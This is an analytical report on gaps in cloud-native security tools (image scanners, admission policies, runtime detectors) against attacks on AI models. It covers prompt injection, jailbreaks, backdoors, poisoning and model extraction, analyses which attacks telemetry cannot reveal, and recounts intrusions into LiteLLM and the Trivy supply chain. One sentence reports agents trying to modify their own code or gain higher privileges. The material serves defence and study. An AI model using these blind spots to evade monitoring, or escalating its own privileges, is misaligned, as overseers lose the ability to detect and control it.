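# Gaps in cloud-native security tools for attacks on AI models

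## Container security tools and attacks on models

Cloud-native security tools protect applications that run in containers, a common way to package and run server software. They scan the packaged software for known flaws, check its configuration, control which programs may exchange traffic, and monitor what the programs do while running. Many organisations now also run AI models in containers protected by these tools. But models are open to their own kinds of attack, which can work through an ordinary-looking input, a training example or a long series of questions, even when the surrounding software has no flaws. The tools may therefore only partly cover these attacks.

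Container security and the study of attacks on models developed in different communities and use different vocabularies. Anyone judging how well container security covers attacks on models needs to know both vocabularies.

### Containers and Kubernetes

A container is a program, or a small group of programs, that the operating system keeps apart from everything else on the same machine, with its own view of files, processes and network. It starts from an image, a read-only package that holds the program and the libraries it needs. A virtual machine does a similar job but carries its own operating system and runs on a hypervisor, the layer that shares out processors, memory and storage. Containers on one machine share a single kernel, the core of the operating system. That makes them a lighter way to run applications, as Baviskar, R and Nath (2026) put it in *From Hypervisor to Container*.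 However, a program that breaks out of its container reaches the machine that hosts all the others. Because every container's requests to open a file or a connection normally pass through the shared kernel, one security tool can watch them all.

Kubernetes runs containers across many machines. An operator writes a manifest, a file that specifies which image to run, the number of copies, the memory and the permissions. Kubernetes then picks the machines (nodes), starts the containers and replaces any that fail. The smallest unit it handles is a pod, which is one or more containers that share a network address and can share storage. A cluster is the set of nodes under one Kubernetes installation.

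Models fit this arrangement well. The main reason, according to the *Cloud Native AI White Paper*, is that different models need different and often conflicting libraries, and containers keep those apart. The paper comes from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and many related projects. A model is a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, stored in files that can run to gigabytes. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang loads those files and runs the trained model on new inputs, grouping incoming requests into batches and returning the outputs. The weights may be inside the container image, or the pod may fetch them from storage when it starts. CNCF also describes keeping models in the registries that hold container images, so that a team can sign and verify them in the same way.

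### What each tool inspects, and when

CNCF's *Cloud Native Security Whitepaper* (2022) divides the life of an application into four phases: develop, distribute, deploy and runtime. Container security tools are easiest to understand when grouped by the phase in which they act.

Image scanners belong mainly to the distribute phase, after a team has built an image and before anyone runs it. A scanner unpacks the image, lists its software packages and their versions, and looks them up in databases of published vulnerabilities. For each match it reports whether a fix exists and how severe the flaw is, usually as a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Many scanners also search for known malware. CNCF recommends scanning images in the build pipeline and repeatedly once they are in use, because researchers keep finding new flaws in existing packages. Scanning doesn't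 fix the flaws, so someone has to act on the findings or a rule in the pipeline has to block the image. Related scanners check manifests for risky settings, such as a container that runs with full administrator rights. Once an image has passed, the pipeline can sign it cryptographically so that a later stage can verify that nobody has changed it since.

Admission control acts during deployment. When someone submits a manifest, Kubernetes first checks who sent it and whether that person or program has permission. It then passes the request to admission controllers, which can accept, change or reject it. Policy engines such as Gatekeeper and Kyverno let a team write its own rules for this step, for example to block containers with administrator rights, images from outside the company's registry, or images without a valid signature. CNCF describes checks at this stage as the last chance to correct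 a workload before it starts. Because the controller inspects requests to Kubernetes, it acts again only when someone creates or changes something.

Network policies and service meshes control traffic between services. By default, any pod in a Kubernetes cluster can open a connection to any other. A network policy restricts this, for example by allowing only the web front end to reach the database, and only on one port. Networking software such as Cilium or Calico enforces the policy and can add finer rules about the type and path of a web request. A service mesh, such as Istio or Linkerd, routes traffic through proxies that run either beside each pod or one per node. Without changes to the application, the proxies encrypt the connection, verify a cryptographic identity at both ends, apply rules about which service may call which, and log the calls.

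A runtime detection tool, such as Falco or Tetragon, monitors processes, files and connections on a running machine and raises an alert when activity matches a rule. It relies on system calls, which are programs' requests to the kernel, for example to open a file or send data. Most such tools collect system calls through eBPF, a Linux facility for running small checked programs inside the kernel. When a program in a container opens a file, an eBPF program attached to that call records the process, container and file path, and the detection tool compares these details with its rules. A typical rule raises an alert when a command shell starts inside a container that should only run a web server. A system's records of its own activity are called telemetry, and everything the tool can detect depends on them. Rules also flag some harmless events, and the share of harmless events that a detector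 flags is its false-positive rate.

Vendors sell combinations of these tools as cloud-native application protection platforms, or CNAPPs. A CNAPP typically combines image scanning, configuration checks and runtime detection in one console and connects their findings, so that a vulnerable package in a pod open to the internet ranks above the same package in an isolated one. The component tools vary by product, so a buyer has to check which ones each product includes.

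### Attacks on models

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest thing to a standard vocabulary for attacks on models. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to existing computer security taxonomies. Under this division, copying a model's weights off a disk is ordinary theft, while reconstructing the model from its answers is an attack on machine learning. The company loses its model in both cases, but the two methods leave quite different traces.

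Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, separately from generative AI, which produces new text or images. They sort attacks by what the attacker wants to damage. Availability attacks block or delay other people's use of the system. Integrity attacks make the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it should. Privacy attacks extract restricted information. Privacy here includes the secrecy of the model itself, which security staff would normally call confidentiality. For generative systems, they add misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

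Attacks on models can be classified by what the attacker must control: some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code that trains it, the inputs at run time, or outside resources that the model reads. Query access, which any customer has, is often enough. White-box attacks assume full knowledge of the model, while black-box attacks assume little or nothing beyond the ability to send queries. Inference-time attacks target a deployed model through its inputs, its outputs or the system that runs it. Other attacks take place during training.

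An adversarial input is an input altered so that the model gives a wrong output the attacker wants. NIST's name for the attack is evasion. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. An attacker with white-box knowledge can calculate it. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, a number *L* that measures how wrong an output is; the attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

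x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image and y is its correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss, and ε sets the size of the change. Stronger methods repeat this step many times while keeping the total change within a fixed limit, and can steer the model's prediction towards a class the attacker chooses.

An attacker with only query access can use the scores or labels a model returns to estimate how to change an input to mislead it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and send the resulting input to the real one, since adversarial inputs often work across models. Some attacks don't require any mathematics. Attackers working against one commercial detector of phishing pages cropped, masked or blurred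 their images. All these attacks require control of an input and harm integrity.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes training data so that the model later misbehaves. This requires a way to insert examples or alter existing ones. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Crude poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, which Vassilev and colleagues count as harm to availability. Targeted poisoning changes the answer on a few chosen inputs and harms integrity. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies the examples but someone else labels them, as happens when people submit files to a malware-sharing service and antivirus signatures determine the labels.

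"Poisoning" can also mean planting text among the documents that a chat model looks up before it answers, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The word has both senses here, though NIST's taxonomy lists planted documents under prompt injection, because the attacker needs control of a document and doesn't touch the training set.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Gu and colleagues built the first example, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a target class, so the trained classifier put any image with the patch into that class. To use this method, an attacker must control some of the training data to plant the backdoor and a later input to trigger it. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other attack in the literature that needs both. An attacker who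 supplies the model or its training code can plant a backdoor more directly. Companies often start from a model that someone else trained, and a backdoor in such a model can survive fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a new task. Backdoors usually harm a model's integrity, but in a chat model the trigger can also be a phrase that switches off its restrictions, which enables misuse.

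Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by sending it many queries and learning from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite results that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in general, but in practice an attacker can settle for a copy that performs about as well on the task. Attackers can solve for weights algebraically, or choose informative queries and train a new model on the replies. Carlini and colleagues used queries alone to recover the internal width and one layer of commercial language models. Extraction harms privacy in NIST's broad sense, and it is often a step towards another attack, since a good copy lets an outsider prepare adversarial inputs with close to white-box knowledge.

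Other privacy attacks recover information about the training data, usually with query access alone. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training set. If the set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership reveals a diagnosis. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so in the simplest version the attacker calculates the loss on the record and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold. Property inference estimates a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute. Reconstruction aims to recover the records themselves. Language models can memorise passages word for word. An attacker who supplies the opening of a passage can sometimes get the rest, including email addresses and phone numbers, and the amount recovered increases with how much the attacker already knows.

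Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions in place of its operator's. It works because the model receives instructions and data in a single stream. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and needs only query access. Attackers use jailbreaks to get round restrictions on outputs, for instance through role play or by encoding a forbidden request so that safety training fails to detect it. They use prompt extraction to obtain the system prompt, which contains the operator's hidden instructions. For some combinations of model and dataset, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts.

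In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read later. The attacker needs control of that resource but may never contact the application, and the victim is often the user. Researchers have shown that such text can make a model give false summaries, or leak a user's data by requesting a web address that contains the data. The risk is greater with agents, which are systems that let a model call tools and act on the results, because a hijacked agent may run code. Together, direct and indirect prompt injection can harm availability, integrity and privacy, and enable misuse.

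An attacker needs only query access to send a model inputs designed to waste computation, which NIST calls an energy-latency attack. The attacker tries to find inputs that defeat the optimisations fast hardware depends on, so that each request takes longer and uses more power. With a language model, plain text may be enough, since an injected instruction can tell the model to do a long or looping task before it answers. The attack harms availability by slowing the service for other users, and the operator pays for the extra computing time.

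### The example cluster

A hypothetical retailer, used here as an example, runs two models on one Kubernetes cluster. The first is an image classifier that checks whether photographs attached to refund claims show damaged goods. The company retrains it monthly on recent uploads. The second is a chat model that answers questions from customers and staff using company documents, including product manuals that suppliers send in. The company downloaded this model and fine-tuned it on old support conversations. An inference engine serves it from pods with graphics processors (GPUs), and a separate database stores the documents in searchable form.

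Together the models receive one million requests a day, or about 12 a second on average. An image scanner checks every image in the build pipeline. An admission policy blocks containers that have administrator rights and images that lack the company's signature. A runtime detection tool with a standard set of rules runs on every node.

Each class of attack has a natural route into this cluster. The table uses NIST's identifiers, which help match a product's claims to an attack. They follow the body of the document by Vassilev and colleagues rather than its index of identifiers, because NIST's publication page has carried a notice since June 2025 of an unspecified error on page x, which is part of that index.

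| Attack | NIST identifier | What the attacker needs here | Harm to the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | NISTAML.022 | A customer account and an altered photograph | Integrity: refunds for undamaged goods |
| Poisoning of training data | NISTAML.013, .024 | Uploads that enter the monthly retraining | Availability or integrity: a worse classifier, or one that errs on a chosen product |
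| Backdoor | NISTAML.023 | Uploads with a trigger and false labels, then a claim with the same trigger | Integrity: refunds on demand |
| Model extraction | NISTAML.031 | An account and many queries | Privacy: a rival copy, or a test bench for adversarial inputs |
| Recovery of training data | NISTAML.032, .033, .038 | Access to the chat window and some knowledge of the data | Privacy: details from old support conversations |
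| Direct prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | Access to the chat window | Privacy or misuse: hidden instructions exposed, forbidden answers given |
| Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | A supplier's manual with planted instructions | Integrity or privacy: false advice, leaked conversations |
| Inputs that waste computation | NISTAML.014 | An account | Availability: slow answers and a larger computing bill |

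An adversarial-input attack that used 1,000 queries would account for 0.1% of one day's requests.

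## Working out what existing tools can and cannot see

A security tool can detect an attack only if the attack changes something the tool records. The retailer can therefore work out much of its coverage before buying or testing anything. It can do this with a coverage map, a table that lists attacks down the side and sources of telemetry across the top. Each cell shows whether the attack changes that telemetry.

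### Drawing up the map

Each row should describe an attack route rather than a goal. A single row for the goal of "model theft" would hide a gap, because copying the weights from disk involves an unfamiliar program opening a very large file, while model extraction consists of a customer's ordinary requests.

The columns should list telemetry rather than products, since two products often read the same system calls and one CNAPP may read several sources. The security team writes down which fields each tool reads and when. For example, an image scanner reads package versions in the build pipeline, while network tools record which services exchanged data, and how much, for as long as the pods run.

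Operations staff usually also collect performance figures, which belong on the map even though they aren't collected for security. A draft paper on AI security by a CNCF working group mentions that general monitoring tools such as Prometheus can track GPU use and inference times.

The timing of a tool's checks is easy to overlook. Hirschberg (2026), in *Why Legacy Security Tools Fail to Protect Cloud AI Workloads*, notes that a running pod can download a new model version or connect to a new source of documents without a redeployment, which would trigger pipeline checks. An inventory made at build time then no longer matches what is running. If the retailer's pods fetch their weights from storage at start-up, the image scanner's cell for a tampered model should read "no", even if the scanner is good at examining model files.

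To fill in a cell, the team assumes the attack has succeeded and asks which recorded field would now have a value that harmless requests rarely produce. If nobody can name one, the team enters "no". Otherwise, the team also records the most common harmless event that produces the same value, because that event will cause most of the false alarms. The team enters "partly" when only certain forms of the attack change the record or when the change doesn't identify the attack.

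The team should also note whether any rule uses the field, because a runtime tool with standard rules may record the connection that matters without raising an alert. Writing a rule takes less work than adding a new source of telemetry, so it helps to list missing rules separately from missing telemetry. The records also have to be genuine. The CNCF working group warns that common ways of sending telemetry tend to default to their insecure versions. It recommends streaming logs to a separate system and signing them, so that an intruder can't change them without being noticed.

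Vendors publish tables of what security tools cover. Hirschberg's compares three kinds of product on seven requirements, including detection of prompt injection and suspicious access to models. He is chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells the product in the third column. The requirements are good questions to ask any supplier, but a buyer should work out the answers independently.

### Two photographs, one trace

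Suppose two customers ask for a refund on a lamp. One photographs a broken lamp, and the other photographs an intact lamp and changes the pixels slightly until the classifier reports damage. The classifier gives both customers the same answer, so any difference in the telemetry must come from the alteration.

| Step | What happens | Harmless photograph | Adversarial photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
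| 1 | The server process accepts a connection | From the web front end, on the usual port | The same |
| 2 | It reads the request | About 2 MB | About 2 MB |
| 3 | It decodes the photograph and resizes it | No new process, file or connection | The same |
| 4 | It passes the pixels to the GPU through the driver | Usual device, fixed amount of data | The same |
| 5 | It sends the answer | "Damaged", to the web front end | The same |

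The kernel can handle the same system calls in the same order for both photographs. The photographs differ in their pixel values and in the numbers that the GPU calculates from them, neither of which appears in a process name, a file path or a network address.

One qualification to step 2 is that added noise often makes a compressed photograph somewhat larger, because compression saves space by simplifying fine detail. But customers' photographs already vary in size by far more than that, and an attacker can save the file at a lower quality to shrink it. A tool could also copy the bytes that pass through the read call, but these differ for every photograph, harmless or not, so a rule would have no fixed pattern to match. Recognising an adversarial input from its content requires a purpose-built detector and usually some knowledge of the model.

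Falco and Tetragon match activity against rules, and as the CNCF working group describes them, neither has anything to match in the second customer's request. Repeated attempts are not much easier to detect. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts produces this trace 1,000 times, but every request reaches the classifier from the same web front end, so the system calls alone don't show that one customer sent them all.

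The same tools do much better against an intruder in the serving software. CNCF's draft cites TorchServe, a program for serving models, in which a chain of vulnerabilities known as CVE-2023-43654 allowed attackers to run their own code, steal models and tamper with them. An image scanner can identify the vulnerable version. If an attacker gets in anyway, a runtime tool may record a shell, a new outgoing connection or an unfamiliar program opening the weights file. The draft also describes a customer who persuaded a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Tahoe for one dollar. That exchange would leave no such trail, because at the level of system calls it was just text coming in and going out.

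### A ceiling for any detector

The two photographs are only one pair, and real requests vary. Across many requests, an attack might still shift the telemetry slightly on average, for instance towards larger files. The total variation distance measures how well the best possible detector could use such a shift to tell attacks from normal requests.

Let P be the probability distribution of the telemetry from harmless requests and Q the distribution for hostile ones. A detector raises an alert for some set A of telemetry values. Its false-positive rate is then P(A), the probability that a harmless request falls in the set, and its detection rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap that any set can produce:

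d(P, Q) = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ Σₓ |Q(x) − P(x)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Because the detector's own alert set is one of the sets in the maximum, it follows at once that

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ d(P, Q)

This holds for a hand-written rule, a threshold or a neural network. It also holds for detectors that make random choices, because each one is an average of detectors with fixed alert sets.

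For example, suppose a tool records only whether a request was short, medium or long. Harmless requests are 70% short, 28% medium and 2% long, while hostile ones are 68% short, 29% medium and 3% long. The differences are 2, 1 and 1 percentage points, and half their sum gives a distance of 0.02. Alerting on every medium or long request would catch 32% of the attacks but also flag 30% of harmless requests.

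That is too many alarms to work with. If the retailer limits the false-positive rate to 0.1%, a distance of 0.02 allows a detection rate of at most 2.1%. If 1,000 of a day's million requests are hostile, that means 999 false alarms and at most 21 real detections. The achievable detection rate can be even lower. In the three-way example, the best the retailer could do at a false-positive rate of 0.1% is to flag one long request in twenty, which would catch 0.15% of the attacks.

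Products that promise to find attacks through better analysis can't increase the distance between telemetry from an attack and telemetry from normal activity, because any score they calculate depends only on that telemetry. The CNCF working group's draft suggests using AI to learn how workloads normally behave and to flag departures. This could well uncover a difference that nobody had written a rule for, but it can't detect an attack if the records are the same as they would be without one.

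However, joining separate sources of telemetry can increase the distance. Suppose 10% of harmless chat requests use an administrative tool and another 10% read the customer database, but none does both. Suppose also that 10% of hostile requests do both and the rest do neither. Each event occurs in 10% of requests in both groups, so the distance is 0 for each source on its own. A rule that joins the two sources and alerts when one request does both catches 10% of the attacks with no false alarms.

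Repeated requests can help in a similar way. If n independent requests each have a distance of d, the distance for the whole series is at most 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. For 100 requests with a distance of 0.02 each, that limit is 0.87, but the actual distance may be much lower. For example, if a harmless request has a 50% chance of falling in the first of two categories and a hostile one has a 52% chance, the distance for 100 requests is only about 0.16. The detector also needs an account name or similar identifier to group the requests.

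Nobody knows P and Q exactly, but the retailer can estimate how far apart they are. It can send harmless and altered photographs to a test copy of the classifier, record the telemetry, train a detector on some of the records and test it on the rest. The detection rate minus the false-positive rate on those remaining records estimates a lower bound on the distance. This takes many requests because, with 1,000 test requests of each kind, sampling error alone can be around 2 percentage points, as large as the distance in the example. With 10,000 of each, it falls to about 0.7 percentage points. An attacker who learns which field reveals the attack may also change that field, so the distance may be smaller for the next attack method than for the one measured.

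Accuracy figures are a poor substitute for this test. Baviskar and colleagues cite a method that sorted network traffic into five classes with 99.761% accuracy. Two kinds of attack, outsiders gaining local access and ordinary users gaining administrator rights, were still hard to tell from normal traffic because their recorded features were so similar to it. On the retailer's traffic, with 1,000 hostile requests in a million, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate. It also matters which attacks a figure refers to. For their review, Baviskar and colleagues searched for work on escapes from virtual machines, container breakouts, vulnerable images and floods of traffic, but none of their search terms named an attack on a model.

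### Attacks that do change the telemetry

Inputs that waste computation, which researchers call sponge examples, are the clearest exception among attacks on models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and does some computation for each token it reads or writes. Odd strings that break into many tokens therefore take more computation than normal prose of the same length. Requests that lead to very long answers also take more computation.

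The damage here is extra computing time, which the retailer can measure. Say that 0.1% of harmless chat requests and 60% of sponge examples take more than 30 seconds. An alert at 30 seconds then has a detection rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the distance must be at least 0.599. The attacker can avoid the alert by keeping each request under 30 seconds, but each request then wastes less computing time. Serious damage therefore takes more requests, and the increase is visible in the request counts.

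Because the GPU processes requests in batches, its total load doesn't show which request used the most computation, so the retailer needs times for individual requests. Even then, a member of staff who asks for a summary of a long manual can cause the same delay as an attacker. There is also less to measure in the image classifier, because it resizes every photograph to the same dimensions and performs nearly the same operations on each. A sponge example therefore matters mainly on hardware that saves time by skipping multiplications by zero.

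Runtime monitoring can sometimes detect prompt injection when the model can use tools. The retailer's chat model only answers questions, so a planted instruction can change an answer without changing any system call. If the retailer let the model run scripts for its staff, a hijacked model might start a shell, open a file of passwords or contact an unknown server. Standard runtime rules cover events like these.

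Hirschberg describes a hypothetical attack of this sort. An attacker's prompt makes a model call an internal administrative tool that it has never used before and that runs with more permissions than it needs. The model then takes customer data from a database and sends it out through a permitted address. In his account, one product records an unusual call among hundreds of alerts, another has listed the excessive permissions for months, and the database reads might trigger an alarm hours later. The log of outgoing traffic shows nothing wrong. The example makes a plausible case for combining data from these sources.

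How much this helps depends on what the model normally does. CNCF's draft reports that agents in closed-off environments have tried to modify their own code or gain higher privileges to reach their goals. But the draft also describes agents that operators want to gain higher privileges, for example to install an urgent security patch. On such a system, an attempt to gain higher privileges can come from a harmless or a hostile request, so attacks are harder to tell apart from normal behavior.

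Hirschberg argues that AI agents have no stable pattern of behaviour for a tool to compare with. Yet his remedy starts by recording such a pattern. The product observes which files, processes and domains an agent uses and later blocks everything else. Both claims can be true if an agent's set of actions is fairly stable but its choice among them isn't. If so, the remedy should work better for an agent with five narrow tools than for one that can run any code. Hirschberg says monitoring uses 1 to 2.5% of processor time and 1% of memory, but he reports no detection or false-positive rates for attacks on models.

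Adversarial images might leave a trace below the level of system calls, in the processor's performance counters. These count events such as cache misses, when data isn't in the processor's small, fast memory and has to be fetched from further away. A detector can run clean images through a model, record the usual counts for each class the model predicts, and then flag any new image whose counts are unusual for its predicted class. The model labels the altered photograph of an intact lamp "damaged", but that photograph may activate different parts of the network than a photograph of a broken lamp does, and so cause different memory accesses. AdvHunter, a research detector from 2024, uses such counters.

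A result from a quiet test machine probably won't carry over to the retailer's cluster. When a GPU does the calculation, the main processor's counters cover only the preparation and the handling of results. Batches mix the work of several customers, and other pods on the node add their own events. A GPU has counters too, but standard matrix calculations follow much the same steps whatever numbers they contain. The cell on the map should stay at "no" until someone has tested such a detector on shared GPU servers under realistic load. Traces that requests leave in GPU memory and shared caches raise separate problems.

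Model extraction is only partly visible to existing tools. Each query looks ordinary, but an attacker may need a great many. If one account sent 50,000 queries in a day, it would generate 5% of the retailer's traffic, and a simple count per account would reveal it. If the attacker spread those queries over 500 accounts, each account would send only 100. Network logs inside the cluster don't help link the accounts, because they show services rather than customers.

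Poisoning through uploads leaves even less evidence. A mislabelled photograph reaches storage by the same path as any other, and the monthly retraining job reads it the same way. Someone who breaks into the storage system to alter the dataset may well trigger an alert, but this attacker only has to submit a claim. Signing the finished model doesn't help, since a model that learned a backdoor from mislabelled photographs still gets a valid signature.

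### How far practitioners agree

The CNCF draft reaches similar conclusions without the mathematics, in three passages headed "Gaps and Opportunities". On platforms, the working group writes that existing tools often overlook GPU workloads and that policies made for AI, such as checks on a model's integrity during deployment, are largely absent. On monitoring, it lists adversarial attacks and model theft among the threats that tools detect poorly, and describes real-time security analysis of AI logs as underdeveloped. On threat detection, it calls poisoned datasets hard to detect and inference-time threats "underexplored by conventional cloud native security solutions".

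The group also writes that CNAPPs have no explicit means of inspecting a model's inner workings, its training data or its guardrails. The group still recommends them because they can stop an attacker from chaining flaws to reach the documents a chat model uses. This assessment fairly summarises what the retailer's map shows, but it rests on practitioners' judgement, and the group reports no experiments that measure the gaps.

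The draft also contains at least one error that matters for a coverage map. It says CleverHans detects adversarial attacks on deployed models. According to its documentation, CleverHans is a Python library for benchmarking how vulnerable machine learning systems are to adversarial examples. Developers use it to generate attacks, and they can train a more robust model on the results. Installing it would not add a detector to the cluster. It may also be out of date, since Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans*, a catalogue entry for the project, dates the last code change to almost two years before the entry.

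A final edit might have caught such an error, but the draft probably hasn't had one. It is marked "First complete draft ready for wider review". According to CNCF's *AI Security Whitepaper Meeting Notes*, the team aimed to finish by the end of February 2025, and the last recorded meeting took place on 21 March 2025. A year later, the publications list on the page of CNCF's *Security Technical Advisory Group* included no paper on AI security. The evidence is weak, since the group worked with a second CNCF group and may have published elsewhere. The draft is separate from the *Cloud Native AI White Paper*, which CNCF did publish.

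An October 2025 CNCF blog post argues that the main risks of running AI on Kubernetes are familiar and that well-known practices can deal with them. The first of the three risks it covers is open traffic between pods, which network policies can restrict. Second, keys for outside AI services may travel unencrypted, partly because servers such as vLLM and Ollama use plain HTTP by default. A gateway with certificates fixes that, and a company can make a stolen key less useful by tying it to fixed network addresses. The third risk is an AI service exposed to anyone who can reach it.

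These measures are sound, and for many organisations they probably deserve to come first, because an attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning to exploit a stolen key or an open endpoint. Several also make attacks on models harder. Attackers can't query a classifier they can't reach, and limiting outgoing traffic can stop a hijacked model from sending data to an unknown server.

However, the retailer has to let customers in, and an adversarial photograph arrives encrypted, through the proper gateway and from a valid account. If planted text makes the chat model produce a link or image address containing private data, the request may come from the user's own browser, outside the cluster, where the limit on outgoing traffic doesn't apply. The post doesn't mention adversarial inputs, poisoning or prompt injection, so it supports only the narrower claim that known practices suffice for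 threats to the network around the model.

CNCF's *LLMs on Kubernetes Part 1* (2026) covers the threats that the October post leaves out. In its example, a chat interface is connected to a language model in a pod. Kubernetes reports healthy pods, clean logs and stable resource use, but it can't determine whether a prompt should be allowed, an answer contains a secret or the model should have access to a tool. The post recommends placing a policy layer in front of the model, which is a job for an AI gateway. According to the post, a gateway can't solve the problem of tampered models, because a team has to check a model's origin before deployment.

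This post isn't neutral either. CNCF published it in collaboration with two software vendors, Cloudsmith and MetalBear, and *LLMs on Kubernetes* (Page, 2026) had used the same opening on MetalBear's blog about seven weeks earlier. But the claim about Kubernetes is easy to check against the request trace, and it holds. The two posts conflict less than they first seem to, because one covers who may reach the model and the other covers what people and documents can make it do once they reach it.

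### The retailer's map

The map below assumes the retailer also collects network logs from inside the cluster and times for individual requests. "Yes" means the attack usually produces a record that harmless activity rarely produces. "Partly" means only some forms of the attack do so, or the record doesn't identify the attack. The first two rows are conventional intrusions, included for comparison.

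| Attack and route | Image scanner and admission policy | Network logs | Runtime detection tool, standard rules | Request times and GPU use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in through a known flaw in the inference engine | Yes: vulnerable version | Partly: unexpected connections | Yes: shell or unfamiliar process | Partly: if the intruder uses the GPU |
| Copying the weights file from disk | No | Partly: large outgoing transfer | Partly: recorded, but may need an extra rule | No |
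| Adversarial photograph | No | No | No | No |
| Poisoning through uploads | No | No | No | No |
| Backdoor planted through uploads | No | No | No | No |
| Model extraction by queries | No | Partly: total volume, but not by customer | No | Partly: higher load |
| Recovery of training data through the chat window | No | Partly: total volume, if it takes many queries | No | Partly: higher load, if it takes many queries |
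| Direct prompt injection | No | No | No; partly, if the model can run programs | Partly: very long answers |
| Indirect prompt injection through a supplier's manual | No | Partly: data sent from the cluster to a new address | No; partly, if the model can run programs | Partly: very long answers |
| Inputs that waste computation | No | Partly: slow responses or high volume | No | Yes: long request times, for strong attacks |

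## Deciding which attacks to cover first

The retailer's map shows that most attacks on its models go unnoticed, and no security team can close that many gaps at once. Which gaps to close first should depend partly on what attackers do in practice. The public record for 2026 is fairly detailed and consists almost entirely of break-ins to the software around models.

### Break-ins to exposed AI services

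Microsoft (2026) investigated intrusions into three AI services reachable from the internet. One was LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway that passes requests from applications to many model providers and often holds the keys for all of them. The others were RAGFlow, which prepares documents for retrieval-augmented generation, and Kestra, which runs automated workflows.

Microsoft thinks the LiteLLM attacker probably used two flaws. LiteLLM lets users test the connection to a tool server before saving it, and the test ran whatever command the user supplied (CVE-2026-42271). The test required a login, but a flaw in the web library Starlette could let an outsider skip it (CVE-2026-48710). The attacker's commands then ran as child processes of the LiteLLM gateway.

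The table lists the steps of the attack in the order Microsoft gives them. The last column is an estimate of what a runtime detection tool with standard rules would do. Microsoft lists alerts from its own product, Defender, for most of these steps, but it doesn't report how quickly they fired or how often harmless activity sets them off.

| Step | What the attacker did | Would an ordinary runtime tool raise an alert? |
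|---|---|---|
| Entry | Made the gateway run a command | Yes, if the command starts a shell; less certain for Python, since the gateway is itself a Python program |
| Theft of keys | Read the gateway's environment variables, which held provider keys, its master key and the database password, and sent them out | Partly: the tool can record the read, but may need an extra rule |
| Delivery | Saved a program in a temporary folder under the name "python3" and ran it | Yes: the program was not in the original image |
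| Mining | Removed rival miners, loaded a kernel module that speeds up mining, and prepared to mine cryptocurrency | Yes for the module; partly for the miner |
| Database theft | Copied the tables of provider keys and of keys issued to the gateway's users | Partly: an unexpected Python process, but a normal-looking database login |
| Persistence | Added a login key to a service account and made files hard to delete | Partly: the tool can record the changes, but may need an extra rule |

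The key theft came first and is among the harder steps to catch. An alert on the miner would arrive after the keys were stolen, but it would still help if the company revoked them immediately. The retailer's admission policy would probably stop the kernel module from loading, because that requires administrator rights, but a miner can run without the module.

RAGFlow is the closest of the three to the retailer's document search, and the attack on it was less noticeable. The attacker changed the application's start-up code so that it copied each new provider key as someone entered it. Microsoft found no miner and no interactive shell. The code ran inside the server process, and its main trace was an outgoing web request to an unfamiliar address. Kubernetes would erase the change when it replaced the pod, unless the altered files were on persistent storage.

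On Kestra, the attacker created a malicious workflow that made the server run shell commands. They used a connection to Docker, the software managing the containers, to read other containers' environment variables, and then installed a miner. Microsoft does not report an adversarial input, poisoned training data or model extraction in any of the three cases.

Other incidents follow the same pattern. Darktrace, a security company, found a LiteLLM gateway mining cryptocurrency in June 2026 while it held permissions for Amazon's hosted models, and SiliconANGLE (2026) called the abuse ordinary. Ray, a framework that spreads AI workloads across machines, accepts jobs without a login by default, so anyone who can reach its job interface can run code (CVE-2023-48022). Its developers dispute that this is a flaw, because they designed Ray for private networks. Oligo Security reported in November 2025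 that attackers were using exposed Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency and attack other clusters. A scanner that only matches package versions can't detect whether a Ray cluster is exposed, but a network policy can block outside access. Brandefense, another security company, describes a login bypass in GPUStack, a manager for GPU clusters. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has added the bypass to its list of exploited flaws.

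### An attack through the security scanner

In March 2026, attackers reached LiteLLM through a security tool called Trivy, an open-source image scanner from Aqua Security. Teams run Trivy in their build pipelines, often close to the credentials they use to publish software.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build automation in late February and stole an access token. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and redirected nearly all the version tags of the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. A tag is a label that points to a particular state of the code, and whoever controls the project can move it. Pipelines that used the redirected tags began running the attackers' code even though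 their owners had changed nothing.

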